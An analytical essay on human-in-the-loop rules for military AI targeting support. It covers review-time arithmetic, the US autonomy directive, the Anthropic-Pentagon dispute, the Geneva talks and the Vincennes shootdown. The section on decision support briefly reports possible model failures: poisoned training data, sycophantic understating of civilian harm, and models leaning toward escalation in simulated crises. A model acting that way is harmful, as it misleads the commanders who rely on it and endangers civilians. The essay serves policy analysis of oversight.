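# Human-in-the-loop requirements for military AI in command and control, and how little technical debate they receive

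## What a human in the loop means in military command and control

A human-in-the-loop requirement bars an automated system from taking a specified action until a person approves it. In military use, that action is usually an attack. The rule matters more now that armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets and draft plans much faster than a human staff can. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, described the usual arrangement in March 2026, during the American air campaign against Iran. In a video reported by the news site DefenseScoop, he said AI tools could turn hours or days of work into seconds, but "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

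That assurance raises two questions. The first is what the approving person must know and be able to do, and what the surrounding system must supply, to meet the requirement in practice. The second is whether people who write about military AI in technical terms treat the requirement as a problem to solve, with quantities to measure and designs to compare, or leave it as a statement of principle. The questions are related because a force can easily build an approval button and then truthfully report that a person makes the final decision, regardless of what that person knows when pressing it.

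### Command and control, and where AI enters it

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and systems through which commanders understand a situation, decide, and direct forces. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) quotes two official definitions. NATO's covers the authority, responsibilities and activities of commanders. The American definition also includes the personnel, equipment, communications and procedures that commanders work through, so under it, software that ranks targets is part of command and control.

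Officers often picture command and control as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. This OODA loop comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, and is usually taken to mean that the side that completes the loop faster gains the advantage. The phrase "human in the loop" is older. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's case against the phrase, finds it in a 1965 review of AI for NASA and notes that many people now conflate the two loops. Scherrenburg's *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* prefers a NATO cycle of connecting, collecting, deciding and effecting, and gives AI a job in each step: routing and translating messages, spotting anomalies in sensor data, simulating courses of action, and making strikes more accurate and measuring their results. A rule that puts a person at the deciding step does not cover the other three.

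For attacks there is a more detailed map, the targeting cycle, which runs from finding and identifying a target to approving, striking and assessing it. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, lists six phases. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe what AI does, or could do, along a shorter version of the same cycle. Together they give roughly this picture:

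| Phase | What the staff does | What AI can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Sets the aims of the operation | Run wargames that inform the aims |
| Target development | Finds, verifies and ranks targets | Nominate and rank targets from patterns in data |
| Capabilities analysis | Compares weapons and their likely effects | Suggest munitions, estimate harm to civilians |
| Force assignment | Gives the task to particular forces | Show which weapons are available |
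| Execution | Carries out the attack | Track the target and report its location |
| Assessment | Judges the result | Estimate the damage |

When Blanchard and Bruun wrote, AI support for the first phase was still mostly an aspiration. The US military has since started Agent Network, a project that the Pentagon's AI office (the CDAO) describes as covering everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence that ends in a strike).

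Staffs do not always have time for the full cycle. They develop planned targets in advance, but a target that turns up unexpectedly goes through a compressed sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An approval step that works well for planned targets may work badly for unexpected ones.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene in time. DiNapoli takes the three terms from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons.

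A system with a human in the loop takes no action if that person does nothing, while a system with a human on the loop goes ahead. The difference matters most when the staff has too much to do. An overloaded person on the loop lets through attacks that nobody has examined, while an overloaded person in the loop delays attacks or starts approving them without looking.

Under these definitions, whether a person is in the loop depends on what counts as "the action in question". *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a British training card from Principles into Practice, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in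 the loop if the action is the launch, but out of it if the action is the final guidance to the target. Both descriptions are correct, although nobody disagrees about how the missile works.

Speed also makes the categories harder to apply. The US Army's C-RAM gun system detects, tracks and shoots at incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target before the gun fires, so formally there is a human in the loop. But a former operator quoted by DiNapoli said this "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to", and some writers count such an operator as out of the loop.

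DiNapoli concludes that the US military should stop using these terms altogether. That seems too strong, since they work reasonably well when the speaker names the action. DiNapoli also lists a more serious defect, which is that the terms don't indicate how well the human does the job, so someone half asleep who approves everything is as much in the loop as someone who checks.

### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

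Public argument about military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person activates them. AI decision support systems, by contrast, analyse data and recommend targets, plans or priorities to a person, but do not use force themselves. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which objects to lumping these technologies together, further divides decision support systems into those that process intelligence and those that nominate targets.

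Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support systems by how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it. If a decision support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. This is why decision support is seen as safer, and why Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, find that it has attracted little policy scrutiny. But this reasoning makes safety depend entirely on the person, and the distinction largely disappears if that person approves every output.

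The same weapon system can move from one category to the other with a change of setting. The American Patriot air defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself.

### A recommended strike

Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example in which intelligence analysts ask a decision support system to find and rank targets in an area. The software combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts in which civilians mention unusual military movement. It returns a ranked list with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target.

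A targeting analyst picks a target and asks the software for ways to strike it. The software pairs available aircraft or other platforms with munitions. Then new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only forces already on station, and the software offers one with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of the harm. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians before the commander approves or refuses the strike.

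The commander still makes the decision and may think hard about the dilemma, but the software has already determined which sites are on the list, in what order, on what evidence, with what confidence figure, and with which weapons on offer. Suppose the concealed vehicles are actually buses. The commander sees a high confidence figure, three kinds of source that seem to agree, and a target about to leave, with nothing on the screen that gives a reason to refuse. Someone might notice the mistake by opening the original image, but not by reading the summary. Omissions are even harder to catch, and although a commander can reject a bad entry, they cannot choose a less harmful option that the software left out.

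Human staffs also filter what reaches a commander. No general reads every intercept, and commanders were approving lists drawn up by others long before AI, so the objection to AI cannot simply be that the commander did not do the choosing. The difference is how well the commander can check the choices. A staff officer can usually explain why a site is on the list, and a human staff can produce only so many entries in a day. Trabucco and Larsen see trouble on both counts, because users cannot inspect how commercial models work and the volume of data may overwhelm human oversight. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe the outcome as a shift from decision-maker to supervisor, in which people keep the authority to decide while the ranking and filtering narrow what they can decide about.

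### What a decision needs

A commander's approval is a decision only if the commander has at least four things: time to consider the case, information beyond the recommendation itself, enough understanding of the system to know where it tends to go wrong, and authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper. A confidence figure, for example, is of little use to a commander who cannot interpret it. If any of the four is missing, the approval is nominal. In 2014 the campaign group Article 36 described the extreme case, a person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else.

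These conditions are close to those that specialists have proposed for meaningful human control of weapons. DiNapoli compares four proposals, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the Center for a New American Security, Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross. All four include adequate information, the first explicitly includes time to deliberate, and three require that a person be able to intervene. DiNapoli rejects this last requirement as too strict because many states already use defensive weapons that do not meet it. The objection has some force against a duty to call off an attack already under way, but much less against a right to refuse a recommendation before anyone has fired, which is all that decision support requires.

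In a large headquarters, the four conditions may be split among several people. A junior analyst may have seen the satellite image but have no power to stop the strike, while the commander has that power but has seen only the summary. The commander's approval is then more than nominal only if the analyst can raise doubts with the commander in time, which depends on procedure and screen design as much as on anyone's character. Even when all the conditions hold, people tend to accept a machine's output with too little checking, which psychologists call automation bias.

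### Reasons for a human decision, and the reason against

The legal argument starts with the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Dorsey worries that software reduces this comparison to a calculation. A model can estimate how many people are in a building, but the law expects a reasonable commander to judge whether that number is excessive given what the attack would achieve. There is no agreed unit for measuring both civilian harm and military advantage.

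Responsibility is the reason officers give most readily for keeping a human in the loop. Scherrenburg argues that a machine can carry out an action but only a human can answer for it. DiNapoli uses a naval accident to show how blame falls on whoever is at the controls and misses the people who designed them. In August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew and later brought charges against the captain and a chief petty officer. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. A person who gives only nominal approval is in a similar position, because they must answer for a choice that someone else's software largely determined.

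People can also catch errors, particularly in situations unlike those the designers trained and tested the system for. This reason for keeping a human in the loop depends more on the four conditions than the other reasons do. A reviewer who has only the system's own summary can catch a contradiction within it, but not a mistake that is consistent throughout.

Another risk is escalation, since a strike that makes tactical sense may widen a war. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research on simulated nuclear crises in which leading language models leaned strongly towards escalation when time was short. Requiring human approval adds political judgement. The delay it causes is also useful here, because it gives governments a chance to find out what has happened before they respond.

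Delay is also the main argument against requiring a human in the loop. If the enemy acts faster than a person can approve a response, the requirement may lead to the deaths of people it was meant to protect. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then in charge of North American air defence, told a Senate committee in 2020 that the military had to move from "human in the loop" towards "human on the loop" to decide "at the speed of relevance". Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, doubted in 2024 that people could still approve each decision an autonomous system makes. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, published by the NATO-affiliated air power centre JAPCC, discusses the same problem with hypersonic weapons, but also warns that brittle automation could suffer cascading failures without people involved.

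How widely the argument applies depends on which side sets the pace. The enemy sets it when firing a missile, and the defender may have only seconds to respond. In a bombing campaign against fixed buildings, the attacker largely chooses how many targets to strike each day, and therefore how much time there is to review them. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a faster pace in such a campaign also means more attacks can take place before better information about the targets arrives.

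### The arithmetic of review time

The time available for review is easy to estimate:

review time per target = reviewers on duty × minutes available ÷ number of targets

In an invented example, a headquarters has ten reviewers on duty at all times, which gives 10 × 1,440 = 14,400 minutes of review a day. With 1,000 targets a day, each gets 14.4 minutes. With 5,000, each gets 2.9 minutes, and the headquarters would need fifty reviewers on duty at all times, or about 150 people working eight-hour shifts, to restore the 14.4 minutes. If two people must examine every target separately, all these times halve.

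If a proper check takes ten minutes, the same ten reviewers can examine 1,440 targets a day. If the software proposes 5,000, the remaining 3,560 must wait, go unstruck, or receive nominal approval. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the reviewers never pause and that targets arrive evenly, whereas unexpected targets tend to arrive unevenly.

The lower of the two invented target counts is plausible. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours of the campaign and more than 2,000 by 5 March. DefenseScoop put the total at more than 5,500 the following week. These counts are not enough for the formula, which also needs the number of reviewers. Nor do they show how much time passed between each target's nomination and its approval, because staffs had probably prepared many of the first day's targets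 beforehand, perhaps with weeks to review them.

A shorter review may be as good as a longer one if the software saves reviewers time searching for files by gathering the relevant images and reports in one place. That argument is less convincing when reviewers save time by reading the software's summary instead of the evidence, because they then lose independent information. An experiment could separate the two cases by planting known errors in the recommendations and counting how many of them reviewers catch at different speeds.

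A technical literature on the requirement would take up that question, along with how many reviewers to assign and what the software should do when the queue grows too long. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* describes a more optimistic view, that better technology will resolve the problems of decision support. Its example is a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that promised machine-learning systems able to explain their own reasoning. Explanations would help with understanding, but 2.9 minutes per target leaves little time to read them. Technical work on the human side does exist. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, a paper largely from the US Army's research laboratory, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) look for ways to combine human and artificial intelligence in a headquarters. They assume that staffs will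 have to decide "at shrinking timescales". The arithmetic suggests treating the pace of decisions as part of the design too, at least where the force proposing the targets also sets that pace.

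## What the rules require: the US weapons directive, the Anthropic dispute and the Geneva talks

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons does not require a person to approve each attack. That policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a first version from November 2012. It binds the US armed forces and nobody else, and because it is a departmental policy and not a statute, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. (Official papers now use two names for the department, since it adopted "Department of War" as a secondary title in September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains.)

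### What the directive requires

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". If an operator can watch the weapon and stop it, the directive calls it operator-supervised but still classes it as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has already selected, one by one or as a "specific target group". Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank.

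Under the US directive, the AMRAAM missile is semi-autonomous because the pilot selects the target before launch, even though the missile finds the aircraft with its own radar at the end of its flight. The directive expressly allows for homing munitions that lock on after launch, provided crews use them in ways that make it likely the seeker will detect only what the operator selected.

| Type of system | Who selects the target | Nearest "loop" term | Senior review? |
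|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | The operator | In the loop | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | On the loop | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
| Other autonomous weapon | The weapon | Out of the loop | Yes, except for some non-lethal uses |
| Separate software that recommends targets | A person, from the software's list | In the loop | The directive does not apply |

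All the weapons in the table must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." More concrete requirements support this standard. Developers must test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing and know how to switch its functions on and off.

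Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Before fielding, the officials must verify, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that someone is monitoring for changes in its data and surroundings, and that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission, the environment or the intended targets requires a new review.

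Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

The two defensive exemptions cover only weapons that select and engage equipment, not people. A gun that shoots down rockets over a base would qualify even if its operator only supervised it. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, legislative text in the AGORA database, provides for the secretary of defence to notify Congress of such waivers.

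### Why it is not a human-in-the-loop rule

Suppose a commander sends a drone to circle for two hours over an area ten kilometres square and attack any mobile radar of a certain model. The commander has studied the area and expects no civilians near the likely positions, but the drone decides which radar to hit. A radar model is a general class of target, not a specific target group, so the drone is an autonomous weapon and needs both senior reviews. Once it has passed them, the commander exercises judgement over the mission as a whole, and nobody has to approve the individual strike.

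Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A former official from the same office wrote in War on the Rocks that people had misread the 2012 version in opposite directions. Campaigners seemed to think that the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon thought that the policy banned autonomous weapons.

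The misreading has continued since the revision. In June 2026 a defence official told the news site NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not use the phrase "in the loop", and its definition of an autonomous weapon is hard to reconcile with that statement. Perhaps the official meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon, but in that sense a landmine also has a human in the loop.

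The directive does not define "appropriate levels" either. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that American diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 on the grounds that the right amount of judgement changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. That is reasonable, because a gun that has four seconds to stop a shell needs a different procedure from a bomber strike on a bridge that has been studied for a week, and a single rule for both would be either useless or dangerous. Human Rights Watch (2023) nevertheless thought the revision had missed an opportunity to clear up the ambiguity.

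The vagueness matters more because outsiders mostly cannot see how officials apply the standard. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to tell reporters which weapons had gone through senior review. Publishing a few decisions, even with the sensitive details removed, would show what "appropriate" has meant in practice.

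The directive treats human judgement partly as an engineering matter. Before a system is fielded, reviewers need a demonstration that the controls, doctrine and training allow operators to exercise that judgement. But the directive doesn't specify how much time an operator should have, or how many of a system's errors a competent operator should catch. Nobody has to set a minimum standard for the operator's performance, although the under secretary for research must oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for the performance of the autonomy.

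### Where targeting software falls

The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems". On the ordinary reading, this exclusion covers a headquarters program that processes intelligence and ranks buildings for attack, because the program has no warhead and fires nothing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also read the directive this way.

The exclusion is not complete, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to identify potential targets, point them out to an operator or prioritize selected targets. Decision support software does the same jobs. The directive could therefore cover a ranking program in a missile battery but not the same program on a headquarters server. In the battery, the rules on testing and controls would apply, but the program would not need the senior review because the operator still selects the target.

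This makes sense if the main danger is a weapon that fires at something nobody chose, but less sense if the danger is a person making a bad choice, because the headquarters program may influence many more strikes than the missile battery does.

### The rewrite and the argument over definitions

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review the policy every year after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for reliable, controllable systems. It does not require a person to approve an attack, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which describes a human on the loop better than a human in the loop.

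The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a new headquarters that is to unite the military's drone programmes and start work by October 2027. The article does not mention a revised directive, which is weak evidence that none has appeared. The last confirmed version of the directive dates from January 2023.

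Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how the department would limit the risks if a quick rewrite shortened testing or reduced the operator's ability to exercise judgement. Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that the existing text could accommodate new technology and that the military would insist on reliable weapons in any case.

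The order also set off an argument about definitions. Tan wants the Pentagon to keep the existing categories and tighten them, starting with "specific target group". In Tan's example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones now hunt for single tanks across the area, are they still attacking the group the commander selected? If so, the swarm is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If not, it became an autonomous weapon in flight without any change to its software. And if it then breaks the law of war, it's unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

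The example shows that the directive's test has an implied time limit, because an operator's selection means less as the battlefield changes. The directive doesn't specify that limit. The Pentagon could fix this with a technical rule, for instance that a selection lapses after a set number of minutes or once the targets have moved a set distance apart.

Tan also asks where "agentic warfare" belongs. The company Scale AI uses this term for AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, favours a larger change: the Pentagon would treat the software that links sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system. That would remove the reason for excluding targeting software. It would also make the category very broad, and officials would need a way to distinguish a program that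 ranks targets from one that only passes messages between headquarters.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A few months before the order to rewrite the directive, the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over the same subject. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company relaxed its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, quotes them as bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans".

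In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude "presents a significant supply chain risk" in the department's systems, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also applied to defence contractors who used Claude in their Pentagon work.

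The government had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, leaving in place Anthropic's exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

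The appeals court was deciding whether the department had grounds under a procurement law to exclude a supplier, so a win for either side is weak evidence of who was right about how much autonomy a weapon should have.

The government's best argument is that companies should not set limits on the use of force. The White House memorandum says no company should be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. "Lethal autonomous warfare" has no settled meaning, and a company might read it more broadly than an officer does, perhaps including the automatic mode of an air defence battery. The officer might discover this only during an attack. Voters can remove the politicians who direct the armed forces, and courts can try soldiers who break the law, but neither has comparable control over a company's terms of service. And if every supplier wrote its own limits,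 a headquarters using models from five suppliers would have to follow five sets of limits.

Anthropic's best argument is that "any lawful use" provides very little protection. American policy permits fully autonomous weapons after a review, and the department can change or waive that review. A ban in a contract would hold even if the policy changed, and by June the president had ordered the department to change it. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model fails, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that commercial models in military use may not have been tested enough for security and reliability. Refusing to sell a product for one purpose is also not sabotage, and the department could have bought a different model for autonomous weapons without declaring Anthropic a risk.

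These arguments are more compatible than they appear from the lawsuits. The Pentagon had good reason to demand that no supplier be able to switch off a system during an operation. Anthropic could have agreed to that and still refused, in advance and in defined terms, to supply fully autonomous weapons. A contract clause could have used the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, with an exception for missile defence. That would not have satisfied a department that objected to any limit set by a private company, which is roughly the position later set out in the memorandum. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

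Neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions covered software that recommends targets to a person in a headquarters who then approves them. NOTUS reports that Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. If a person approved each attack, that use was compatible with both the company's ban on autonomous warfare and the Pentagon's "any lawful use". The court case was about weapons that may not yet exist, and the two sides had no comparable dispute about the use already under way.

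### The defence authorisation bill

Congress has come closer to that subject in the annual defence authorisation bill. NOTUS reported in June 2026 that the Senate's version for 2027 would forbid the armed forces to use AI to plan attacks without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also bar AI from deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon. Other provisions would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers the committee's approval of these rules.

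The clause on planning applies the directive's standard for weapons to an earlier stage. Decision support software helps plan attacks, so the clause would cover programs that the directive leaves out. It would also be law, so the Pentagon could not remove it by rewriting a policy. But the bill doesn't explain what human judgement in planning would involve, so a quick approval of a finished list might satisfy it. The full Senate had not yet taken up the bill in June, and the final text may differ.

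The previous year's act required the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses and to set up a committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Such a framework could cover targeting software without anyone having to decide whether the software is a weapon. But it would test the model rather than the conditions in which people use it, so a model could pass every test even if its users had only three minutes per target.

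### The Geneva talks

Governments have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its members decide by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that most of the others support, and a few did so at a review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026.

Most participating governments thought the existing laws of war were not written for machines that make targeting decisions, according to the legal news site Jurist. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons.

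The 128 member states settled on a compromise. A group of government experts will draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, and the members will not decide whether to make it binding until the draft is finished. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on a binding text, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. The states that blocked a treaty mandate in November can also block a binding text in 2028.

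The instrument's wording on human judgement and control is still undecided. The Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The United States uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" at home, and Britain uses "appropriate human oversight", according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. The choice of phrase may matter less than whether a person who sets the time and area of an attack has sufficient control over it, or must also approve each target. The invented drone looking for radars would be lawful if setting the time and area is enough, but unlawful if a person must approve each target.

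Decision support appears to fall outside the mandate, because the United Nations describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Software that leaves the engagement to a person does not fit that description. The experts could try to widen the subject, but the members have asked them for an instrument on autonomous weapons.

An instrument that restricts only weapons that attack without human intervention could give governments a perverse incentive to add a brief approval step. Even a two-second step would put a system outside the restriction. To prevent this, the drafters would have to define what counts as human intervention, which would again raise the question of how much time, information, understanding and authority the person approving needs.

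### Decision support and the law of war

Rosen and Anderson-Samways call decision support a neglected source of risk, and part of their case is about how the software could fail. An enemy might corrupt a model's training data or feed the model false sensor readings during a battle. Training might teach a model to favour minor targets that are easy to confirm over important ones that are not. A model that tends to give users the answers they want might understate expected civilian harm when a higher figure would hinder the mission. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments with leading models. The memo says it is plausible that they could occur in military systems, not that they have already happened there.

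The memo's other concern is that analysts who rely on the software for years may lose the ability to do the work without it, and then they can no longer check it. They may also accept a recommendation more readily when it matches what they expected.

The paper proposes that the Pentagon extend the directive to decision support. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement, a readable record of the model's reasoning would be kept, and lawyers would review the software as a means or method of warfare. Operators would also have to carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. That last proposal is a true human-in-the-loop rule, but it would reduce the number of targets reviewers could handle. The ten reviewers in the earlier example could check 1,440 targets a day, or 480 if each target needed such a check at three stages.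 The rule would also be stricter for software that only gives advice than the directive is for a weapon that selects targets by itself.

Defenders of the existing law reply that none of this is necessary, because the law of war binds whoever orders an attack. A commander has the same duty to spare civilians whether the target came from a junior analyst, an informer or a language model. The article on The Cove says the policies of Australia's coalition partners are worded differently but rest on "one legal substrate". *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes a related case about autonomous weapons and argues that critics should "identify actual problems rather than chasing phantom concerns". It points out that the usual definition of such weapons already covers ordinary systems that have been in service for decades. The defenders' reply is stronger for decision support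 than for autonomous weapons, because with decision support an identifiable person makes the decision.

The reply is right that existing law applies. A commander who approves a list without reading it may well be breaking the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets. But the law judges commanders largely by the information they had, or should have had, when they decided. In the earlier case of the buses that looked like military vehicles, a court might find that a reasonable commander, seeing the same screen, would have approved the strike. The passengers would then have been killed without anyone breaking the law, and nobody would have a legal reason to repair the software.

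Engineering rules address such cases in advance. If the same program were part of a missile battery, the directive would require realistic tests, data sources that staff can audit, and monitoring for changes in the surroundings. A headquarters could adopt those rules without waiting for a treaty or a new definition of a weapon. Although the article on The Cove finds a common legal basis, it ends with five draft procedures for military units, which it offers because official doctrine has not yet supplied any.

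## Air defence: the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

Air defence crews have supervised automated weapons since long before today's AI, often with only minutes or seconds to judge what the machine shows them and decide whether to fire. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system, and the US Army's Patriot, among the weapons that can engage a target without human action under defined conditions. Crews were supervising their systems when the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and when Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

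### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil airlines shared with the Iranian military. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate Stark by mistake the year before, Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and there had been intelligence warnings of trouble over the 4 July weekend.

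The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony, and the two diverge sharply. Times below are in GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the people did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New aircraft 47 miles away at 900 feet | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
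| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reported a military radio code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship proposed to fire at 20 miles; the regional commander agreed but ordered a warning first |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain held fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, a petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending |
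| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, over 12,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit |

All 290 people on board the airliner died. It had climbed throughout its flight, stayed inside its air corridor and answered the ship's automatic identification queries with a single code, of a type that both civil and military aircraft use.

The F-14 report came partly from how one console worked. The operator selected the airliner as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The console's listening range did not move with the selected aircraft, so it kept picking up replies from around Bandar Abbas, where a military plane on the ground may have sent the code. One officer later jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge the report.

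The altitude error is harder to explain, because the petty officer's own console must have shown the aircraft climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. Investigators also thought the petty officer might have read out the falling range and listeners might have mistaken it for altitude.

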